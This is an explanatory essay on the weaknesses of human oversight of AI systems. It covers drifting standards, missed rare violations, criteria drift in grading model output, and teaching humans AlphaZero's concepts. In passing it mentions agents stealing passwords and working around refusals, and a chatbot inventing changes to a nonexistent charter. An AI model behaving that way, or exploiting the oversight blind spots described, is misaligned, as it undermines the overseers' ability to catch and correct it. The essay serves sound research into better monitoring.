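The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the prevalence dropped from 50% to 6% all at once. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed. In another version, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with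 no instruction, but about 27% larger with the instruction alone. The category widened in every group, but each had only about 23 people, so the differences between groups may not mean much.

The same thing happened with 800 computer-generated faces. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier considered harmless.

The last experiment comes closest to an overseer's work. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics committee, approving or rejecting 240 short proposals for scientific studies. The researchers had used other people's average ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they wanted to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. In an unethical one, they would lick a piece of frozen human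 faeces.

For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell in steps from a third of the first 96 to about 4% of the last 72. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start, while students who saw a constant share did not. All the students could take as long as they liked over each proposal, so haste wasn't the cause.

It isn't obvious that the students were wrong. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should widen her idea of a ripe banana when yellow ones run out, but a radiologist shouldn't widen her idea of a tumour when tumours become rare. With the itching plant, as with Julie and Mark, no test could show that the later standard was the worse one. But whether a committee approves a study shouldn't depend on how many appalling proposals it has read that day. The students' concept of an unethical study therefore failed the test of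 stability. (Criteria drift, in which evaluators change their standards because of what they find in the outputs, is a separate problem.)

### How a dot becomes bluer

A theory that the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965 offers an explanation. According to range-frequency theory, people judge where something stands partly by its distance from the extremes and partly by its rank among the other things they have seen:

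J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment. R is the item's position within the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of items that rank below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the range matters compared with the rank.

Suppose that colours run from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue), that w is 0.5, and that a person calls a dot blue if J is above 0.5. A dot at 0.45 has an R of 0.45. If the stream's colours are evenly spread, 45% of dots are more purple, so F is also 0.45. J is therefore 0.45, and the person says "not blue".

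Now suppose that 94% of dots come from the purple half, between 0 and 0.5. The extremes are the same, so R is still 0.45. But nine tenths of the dots in the purple half are more purple than this one, which makes F equal to 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. The judgment becomes

J = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.65

and the person says "blue". With these numbers, the boundary between the two answers moves from 0.50 to about 0.35, so every dot between those points changes category.

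This could explain why instructions to be consistent didn't help. A student who tries to give the same dot the same answer still goes by how blue it looks, and the dot now looks bluer. Some evidence suggests that appearances do change. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, people judged how similar colours were without sorting them into categories. Their judgments still depended on whether the colours came equally from both categories or 90% from one.

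Range-frequency theory also predicts how to undo the shift. Adding a few much bluer dots to the stream lengthens the range and lowers R for the other dots. In the example, extending the scale from 1 to 2 would halve R for our dot and lower J from 0.65 to about 0.54. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that Levari tried something like this in 2022, and that it reduced or eliminated the effect. According to the 2025 abstract, however, a rival account, criterion setting theory, could also predict the size and timing of the colour shift.

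If the theory applies to logs, the analyst has a further problem, because her engineers may have eliminated the worst behaviour altogether, whereas the students still saw a very blue dot now and then. Suppose password theft used to mark the top of her severity scale at 1, the cache episode was at 0.45, and nothing she sees now is above 0.6. The cache episode's R rises to 0.75 and its rank rises too, so she would judge the agent more harshly for the same behaviour as last year.

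### Missing what is rarely there

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are usually absent, but they typically make the opposite mistake, missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that people missed.

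Professionals show this effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped extra cases into the normal work of 14 radiologists screening for breast cancer. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Six of them also read cases in a laboratory, where cancer was common among the cases. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in their everyday work than in the laboratory.

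People might miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they now want more evidence before they say yes. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two measures. Both use the hit rate H, the share of real targets to which a person says yes, and the false alarm rate FA, the share of everything else to which she says yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

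c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart, and is 0 if she is guessing. The criterion, c, is positive if she is reluctant to say yes and negative if she says it readily.

The table shows three imaginary overseers who are equally good at telling violations from harmless behaviour. Each reads 1,000 logs, of which 20 contain a violation.

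| Overseer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to say yes | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 302 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 3 | 155 |
| Reluctant to say yes | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 65 |

The reluctant overseer makes the fewest mistakes, because nearly all the logs are harmless and she leaves most of those alone. If every mistake did the same harm, she would be right to become reluctant as violations became rare. But if one missed violation does more damage than a hundred needless pauses, she is the worst of the three. The low-prevalence effect is therefore not simply carelessness, because people may be reducing the number of their errors when they should be reducing the harm those errors do.

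Most of the effect comes from the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target among other items. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. But the criterion moved more when prevalence dropped further, which would be unlikely if the effect were not real.

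### What people learn from their answers and errors

The students who judged dots became more willing to say yes, while the baggage screeners became more reluctant. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference. Levari's students never learned whether their answers were right, but many people in search experiments found out after every trial.

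They repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both cases, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and 10% of the remaining 400 were. With feedback, people said "blue" less often for every shade once blue dots became rare. Without feedback, they said it more often. Sensitivity stayed about the same, so the same people moved their criterion in opposite directions with and without feedback.

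Lyu and colleagues think people try to correct themselves using whatever information they have. Without feedback, a person knows only her own answers. She notices that she keeps saying no, suspects that she has become too demanding, and starts to say yes to doubtful cases. With feedback, she can see her errors, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare. The neutral overseer in the table makes 158 errors, 155 of them false alarms. If she found out about each one, she would probably conclude that she was too quick to say yes.

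When people got feedback, they also missed some of the bluest dots, whose color was clear. They answered slightly faster when blue dots were rare, so part of the problem may be that they stopped looking carefully.

The order of the sessions mattered as well. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted shapes into rounded "Boubas" and bumpy "Kikis". Those who began without feedback widened the category of Boubas when Boubas became rare, but those who had just finished the session with feedback did not. They stayed about as reluctant to call a shape a Bouba as they had been at the end of that session, although the feedback had stopped and Boubas were common again at the start of the new one.

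Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found similar carry-over on a much larger scale. On a phone app, 803 people from 78 countries made more than 300,000 decisions about whether a picture showed a skin cancer or a harmless mole. After a block of 80 pictures in which cancers were rare and people received feedback, they were more reluctant to say "cancer" in the next block. They were readier to say it after a block with feedback in which half the pictures showed cancer. The effect lasted through the whole next block and did not depend reliably on how long people waited before starting it, even though some waited until another day. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on what followed.

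### Does the category always widen?

The reluctance that comes with feedback is the more reliable of the two effects. In Wolfe's study, people without feedback became very slightly more willing to say "cancer" when cancers were rare, but the change was so small that it could have been due to chance.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found a similar result with blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. They tested 25 novices and 21 medical specialists, mostly laboratory technologists. When the prevalence of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" if they had feedback, though the specialists' criterion moved less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted reliably. The researchers suggest that categories widen most when people have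 no clear standard. Identifying blast cells has a clearer standard than naming a dot's colour, because each cell either is or isn't a blast cell.

Albrecht and Spektor have other reasons to doubt that the widening is universal. They cite work by Sean Devine and colleagues in which judgments of women's body size shifted with the prevalence of thin bodies, but judgments of men's body size did not. Young men's judgments did shift when the prevalence of muscular bodies changed, according to the title of the later study. So people's standards may be more likely to shift for qualities their culture has taught them to watch for. Whether something is ethical is probably one of those qualities, but that is a guess.

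They also trained a small neural network to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. The two categories were equally common in the first half of training, but in the second half 90% of the numbers came from the lower half of the scale. On a similarly uneven test set, the network identified only 61% of the numbers in the rare upper category, although 99% of those it put there were correct. It applied the rare category too narrowly, which is the opposite of what Levari's students did.

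The network's result is weaker evidence about people than it looks because, although the network received no feedback during the test, it had learned from correct answers throughout its training. The closest human comparison may be the people who judged Boubas with feedback first, and they didn't widen the category either. The result is more useful as a warning about automated monitors. Albrecht and Spektor point out that any system that learns to make as few errors as possible will favour the common category, unless its designers give extra weight to the rare one.

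### When three reviewers are worse than one

A vote among several people can correct for one person's unreliable criterion if they make different mistakes, but low prevalence pushes them all towards the same one. Companies use such votes when they pay people to label examples of fraud or disease for training AI systems to recognise them.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for blast cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Suppose that each reviewer independently recognises a blast with probability p, and that three reviewers vote. The majority is right if all three recognise it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.489, this gives

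0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484

so the majority misses 51.6% of blasts, slightly more than one reviewer alone. With seven reviewers, the same reasoning gives about 52.4%. If each reviewer missed only 30%, three of them would miss 21.6%, so voting would help. The turning point is a miss rate of one half. Beyond it, each extra pair of reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

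In the students' actual answers, larger groups also missed more blasts when prevalence was 10%, but fewer when it was 25% or 50%.

These students received no feedback during the main part of the experiment, which on Lyu and colleagues' account might have made them readier to say yes. But the experimenters had told them before each block how common blasts would be. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite this experiment as evidence that knowing the base rate is enough to make people reluctant to say yes. On this view, feedback matters largely because people learn from it that targets are rare, so those who already know this don't need it.

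### Balanced feedback and recalibration

If feedback can make people reluctant, a different mix of feedback might make them less so. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people who competed for small prizes by labelling blood cells on the same app that Wolfe had used. The app gave feedback on a third of the images and used these to score the players. The other two thirds were the images that needed labels, and 20% of those showed blasts. Some players also saw blasts in 20% of the images with feedback, while others got balanced feedback, with blasts in half of the images.

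When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, individual players missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. Balanced feedback reduced the misses but increased the false alarms, bringing the two rates much closer together. It did not make players better at telling blasts from healthy cells, but the change is still worthwhile if missing a leukaemia does more harm than taking a second look at a healthy cell.

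The second remedy was to correct the labels afterwards. Some players gave a probability that each cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. When Epping and colleagues averaged these probabilities over nine players, after adjusting each player's answers individually, the averages were much too low. Of the images that scored between about 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters were in fact blasts. The researchers corrected this with a formula that stretches and shifts the odds:

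ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the group's average and f(p) is the corrected probability. The computer fits α and β to the images with known answers, then applies the formula to the rest. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.69, an average of 36% becomes about 75%, so a cell the group would have called healthy now counts as a blast.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, groups of nine that simply voted yes or no missed 28% of blasts. With the correction, groups missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells, somewhat more than without it. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the correction would reduce missed blasts from 56 to 18 and add at most 24 false alarms. It had to be applied at the group level. Adjusting only each player's own answers raised the individual miss rate to about 58%, perhaps because each player had seen too few images with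 known answers for a reliable adjustment.

Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on the labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, almost as many as the votes had missed. A company that trains an automated monitor on its analysts' verdicts could build their reluctance into the monitor in the same way.

### Which mistake should we expect from an overseer?

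None of these people were watching an AI agent. They judged dots, shapes, faces, cells and one-sentence proposals, usually hundreds in a row, while an analyst may read a few long logs a day. Applying the results to her is an extrapolation, but they suggest the following:

| What the overseer knows | Likely change when misbehaviour becomes rare | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| She learns after each judgment whether it was right | More reluctant to say yes | Misses real misbehaviour |
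| She gets no feedback but knows that misbehaviour is rare | More reluctant to say yes | Misses real misbehaviour |
| She gets no feedback and doesn't know how rare it is | Readier to say yes, or no change | Objects to harmless behaviour |

Few overseers probably fit the third row for long. Someone who approves an agent's actions all day soon believes that nearly all of them are fine. She also gets little feedback, and it is likely to be one-sided, because users complain about needless stops but may never notice a violation. Wolfe makes the same point about airport screeners, who discover a false alarm when they open the bag but probably never hear about a weapon they missed. In the experiments, people became reluctant even though they learned about both kinds of error, so an overseer who hears only about her false alarms may become more reluctant than they did.

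People often miss errors when they review AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. But the study didn't vary how common the errors were, so it can't show that physicians missed them because they were rare.

Concepts are more likely to widen in work like the ethics committee's, such as a weekly meeting that decides whether borderline incidents count as "deceptive". The members have no official answers to check their judgments against. If the agents improve, the members may keep finding about as much deception as before, and anyone who relied on their counts would underestimate the improvement. The same company could therefore have staff who miss serious violations and a committee that condemns trivial ones.

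Both remedies in the blood cell experiment required images whose correct labels were already known. A company can mix old logs with agreed verdicts into the analyst's work, so that she sees violations often enough to keep looking for them. It can do this for stolen passwords, but not for misbehaviour that nobody has identified yet. Practice on familiar violations might make her readier to stop an agent that does something new, or it might only teach her to look for the familiar ones.

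## What happens when people work out their standards by looking at AI output?

Unlike the researchers in the blood cell experiment, people who use a language model for something new usually don't have a set of right answers. They have to decide what counts as a good output, often while reading the outputs. An analyst who reads her first fifty agent logs without a written rule does the same. What she reads may change her standard, even if the share of bad logs stays constant. This change, called criteria drift, could make her a better judge or lead her to accept whatever the agents usually do.

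### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine people using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. All nine had built systems with language models at work. They received 100 tweets and answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model instructed to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. They chose criteria and marked answers good or bad, and EvalGen then looked for checks (short programs or questions to another model) that agreed with their marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

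Participants needed criteria to mark the answers, but they worked out those criteria by marking. Two marked a few answers before choosing any criteria, and one of them said they would not have thought of all the rules from the instructions alone. Another participant, who had started with criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they came across a kind of bad answer they had not thought of. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. For example, two people required the names in an answer to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any answer with even one name that wasn't. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were proper nouns.

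Adding a criterion makes a standard stricter, while reinterpreting one can make it stricter or looser. Under this reinterpretation, answers that the same people had just rejected would have passed. The analyst might add "names its sources" after reading a report that named none. She might also soften "stops after a refusal" to "usually stops after a refusal", because the agents she watches seldom stop.

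Marking also revealed disagreements that the wording of the criteria had hidden. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant took the criterion to mean that the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second participant.

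One of the two people who wanted to relax the proper-noun rule also twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. An auditor would have seen a steady standard, and the tool would have built its checks on an opinion its user no longer held. Consistent marks are therefore weaker evidence of a stable concept when evaluators can see their earlier marks.

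Nine people are enough to show that drift happens to experienced developers, and their remarks suggest why, but the sample is too small to show how common it is. Even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true figure from about 21% to 86%. These nine had answered a Twitter post about "who validates the validators", so they probably already had doubts about evaluation. Nobody checked whether their later criteria were better than their earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and they compare evaluators to courts, which never stop getting new kinds of cases. But the study had a limit of 40 minutes, so it can't show whether drift would fade after a day or a month.

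### Learning or capitulation

When an evaluator changes her criteria after seeing AI output, the change counts as learning if she has learned more about what the task requires, and as giving in if she has merely got used to what the system does. Similarly, a teacher who revises her marking scheme after the first twenty essays may have noticed that the question was ambiguous, or she may have lowered the pass mark because nearly everyone was failing.

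In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found changes that look like each of these. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received dietary advice or tutoring. Each participant wrote criteria for answers to three requests in one field, such as a request for help losing weight. Participants wrote some criteria after reading only the request, then added to or revised them after reading answers from three language models.

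The dietitians wrote some of the later criteria to correct the models. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian thought potentially harmful, so she added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. In other criteria, the dietitians endorsed what a model had just done. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, one wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is an ideal choice. Before they saw any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding.

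The dietitians may have realised that patients can't use advice they don't understand, or they may have based their criteria on the strengths of the three fluent, neatly formatted answers they had read. Szymanski and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves and compare it to overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because everyone in a field read the same three answers to each request. Experts, lay people and language models all wrote more similar criteria after reading them, which could mean that they had all recognised a good feature or that the same examples had influenced them all.

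### How to tell them apart

Evaluators can test whether their standards have shifted by regrading early items blind. Suppose the analyst judged 40 logs in January and called 20 of them intrusions. In June, a colleague mixes the same 40 in with new ones, with the names changed and her old verdicts removed. If she now calls only ten of them intrusions, all from the original 20, her standard has loosened. If she instead clears ten of the original 20 and flags ten logs that she had passed, she has either changed what she looks for or is less consistent than she thinks. Regrading the logs again a few weeks later would help to tell which, because she should give the same answers both times if she is following a new rule.

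Regrading shows whether a standard has moved, but not whether it has got worse, since a looser standard may be better. Researchers could also compare two groups of developers who have seen different outputs. The first group would mark answers from a careful model that lists only proper nouns, and the second would mark answers from a sloppy model that often includes an ordinary word. Both groups would then mark the same third set of answers. If the second group passes more of them, the outputs people saw have affected their standard.

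Even that gap could be justified, because the second group has had a chance to learn something the first hasn't. Perhaps they realised that readers use the lists only to look up names, so a stray word does no harm. The researchers could give the first group this reason without showing them the sloppy answers. If the first group accepts it and the gap closes, the second group had probably learned something. If the best anyone can say is that the model does it all the time, developers who never saw that model have no reason to change their minds.

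The analyst's improved definition of intrusion would pass this test, because the file that was locked for only a minute would have been a good reason to change the definition even if no agent had worked around a refusal.

### Annotators who became more confident

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, ran something close to the first test. They asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 more over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

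In the second round, annotators kept an average of only 65% of their labels for each technique. They kept 75% for "door-in-the-face", in which someone makes an outrageous request so that the next one seems modest, but only 41% for the vaguer "liking". The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so the annotators had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

The researchers think these changes probably reflect growing competence. Annotators spent less time on each dialogue (5.9 minutes, down from 6.6), and all groups became more certain of their answers. The experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, an average of 3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3. Language models learned slightly more from the later labels than from the earlier ones. Given 30 labelled examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier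 ones. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match with the annotators' majority verdicts on other dialogues.

However, those majority verdicts came from the same 25 people, and there were no independently correct labels to compare with. The higher score shows that the annotators' later labels fitted better with the group's labels from the middle weeks, and it would have risen in the same way if they had all picked up the same bad habit. If they were all learning to recognise the same techniques, they should also have agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It rose a little among the experts (0.383 to 0.405) and not at all among the others (0.290 to 0.286). The experts may well have learned something, but the clearest change among the others was in how sure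 they felt.

### Long answers and costly corrections

Evaluators who haven't settled on criteria can still score an answer by how it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. In the first round, they scored each answer on a long list of criteria but often confused one with another, such as correctness with depth. Their scores mostly followed a general impression. They tended to like longer answers and answers with more references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. When asked about the rights of bus passengers whose trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386, but Gemini's answer was not proportionately better.

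In the last round, the prompts contained false premises. One was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that no such charter existed but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected.

There were only three evaluators, all from the research team. The researchers also didn't vary length while keeping the content constant, so they can't show that length caused the higher scores. But Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. Developers also train models on people's ratings, which can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

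People also respond to how much work it takes to object. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants said whether it was right. The researchers had actually prepared the figures using values that experts had already checked, so they knew which were wrong.

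Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false objections, so their overall accuracy was no worse. But an overseer who can approve an agent's action with one click, and has to write an explanation to refuse it, will probably approve more actions that should be refused, including the ones that matter most.

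Some participants saw three correct figures first and the others saw three wrong ones, but both groups judged the remaining seven about equally well. Three examples may have been too few to change what people already thought of AI. Participants who had expressed a more favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference to accuracy.

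The kind of error mattered far more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as a wrong digit, and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Settling the criteria in advance is evidently not enough if people check whatever is easiest to check.

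### Judging research that nobody has done yet

Unlike emissions tables, proposals for new research have no right answers when somebody has to decide whether to pursue them, and AI systems can now write them in large numbers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 of them. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

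Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a fairer check than comparing discussion partners, who may agree only because one persuaded the other. Researchers preferred the same proposal as someone in the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards; chance would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

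The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was highly confident in her revised scores for both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and her preference became the correct answer. To estimate how often other experts would agree with these answers, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher, which gave 77% agreement. A more direct comparison, using only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' answer 60% of the time.

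The 77% applies to proposals that at least one expert found easy to tell apart. Agreement on ordinary proposals is likely to be much closer to the original 53%. The 77% also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposals led to anything.

Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a literature search can fix those. In another 23% they had different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and experiments might eventually settle those disagreements. But in 21% the experts gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and they could still disagree about that after the research was finished.

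## Can people learn concepts that an AI has and they lack?

An overseer may have to judge a system that relies on a distinction no person has drawn. If she can learn the distinction from examples, she has some chance of understanding what the system is doing. Chess and Go are good for testing whether people can learn such distinctions, because programs play both games far better than people do and the result of a game shows who was right.

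AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it had still learned many of the concepts human players use, which they could read from the numbers inside its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

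### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a list of numbers. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched, the list has 16,384 entries. AlphaZero also looks ahead, which leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and the lines it rejected. The researchers looked for a second list, v, that could tell these lines apart by giving each position z a score:

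score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

Positions along the preferred line had to score higher than positions along the rejected ones. Many lists v meet this condition, so a computer chose the one with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, which leaves most entries at zero. Suppose a toy network has only three numbers per position, the preferred line leads to (2, 5, 1), and the rejected line leads to (2, 3, 1). Only the second number differs, so v is (0, 1, 0), and the preferred position scores 5 while the rejected one scores 3.

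Schut and colleagues use "machine concept" to mean a direction in the network's internal space, here v. It becomes a person's concept only if she learns to use it herself.

Many of these directions are useless for teaching because they represent something every player knows or apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers first tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

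They then checked for novelty, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the directions left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The second filter finds patterns missing from the games people have played, though somebody may still have thought of them.

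### Four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won a world title. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase, and the players were not told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

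The preprint gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, which hardly changes the total.

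In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn push exposed Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn push, the sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

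The grandmaster who studied another concept, which involved valuing space above material, did not learn it. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, but not the whole plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could answer with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give king safety and material more weight than AlphaZero does, and that people may need more examples to learn this concept.

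In the final phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. The researchers suspect that the players had learned the idea but fell back on familiar strategies. That is plausible, but strong players consider several moves in any position, so the notes are evidence of learning only if the players mentioned AlphaZero's moves less often before the lesson. If they had learned the idea, they didn't yet trust it enough to act on it. An overseer might likewise notice the right explanation for an agent's behaviour and still approve the action.

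### The missing control group

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and one player contributed five of the 11 extra correct answers. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but these results can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than the published figure implies, although luck alone is still an unlikely explanation.

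The players may also have learned something more general than the 13 concepts. Seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero ignored the obvious plan might have led them to look harder at strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players who already look for such moves routinely.

They did make this comparison for the network, and found that earlier versions of AlphaZero improved much less when trained on random positions from its games than on positions that shared a concept. The same comparison for people would have required another group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test. Without that group, the study supports the claim that top players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after a short lesson, but we can't tell whether they learned these particular concepts.

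### A machine's strategy in ordinary hands

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a control group and 1,155 participants who were not experts. Each participant chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the 400-point links, but people tend to avoid losses.

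The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then left demonstrations for the next generation. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

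In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people in every later generation learned it. In the other six, it appeared and then died out. Across all 15, about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation described the strategy when asked to write down how they had approached the task. The next generation never saw these notes, so it had to learn from the demonstrated moves. The 15 populations' advantage over the all-human populations shrank from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to about 229 in the last.

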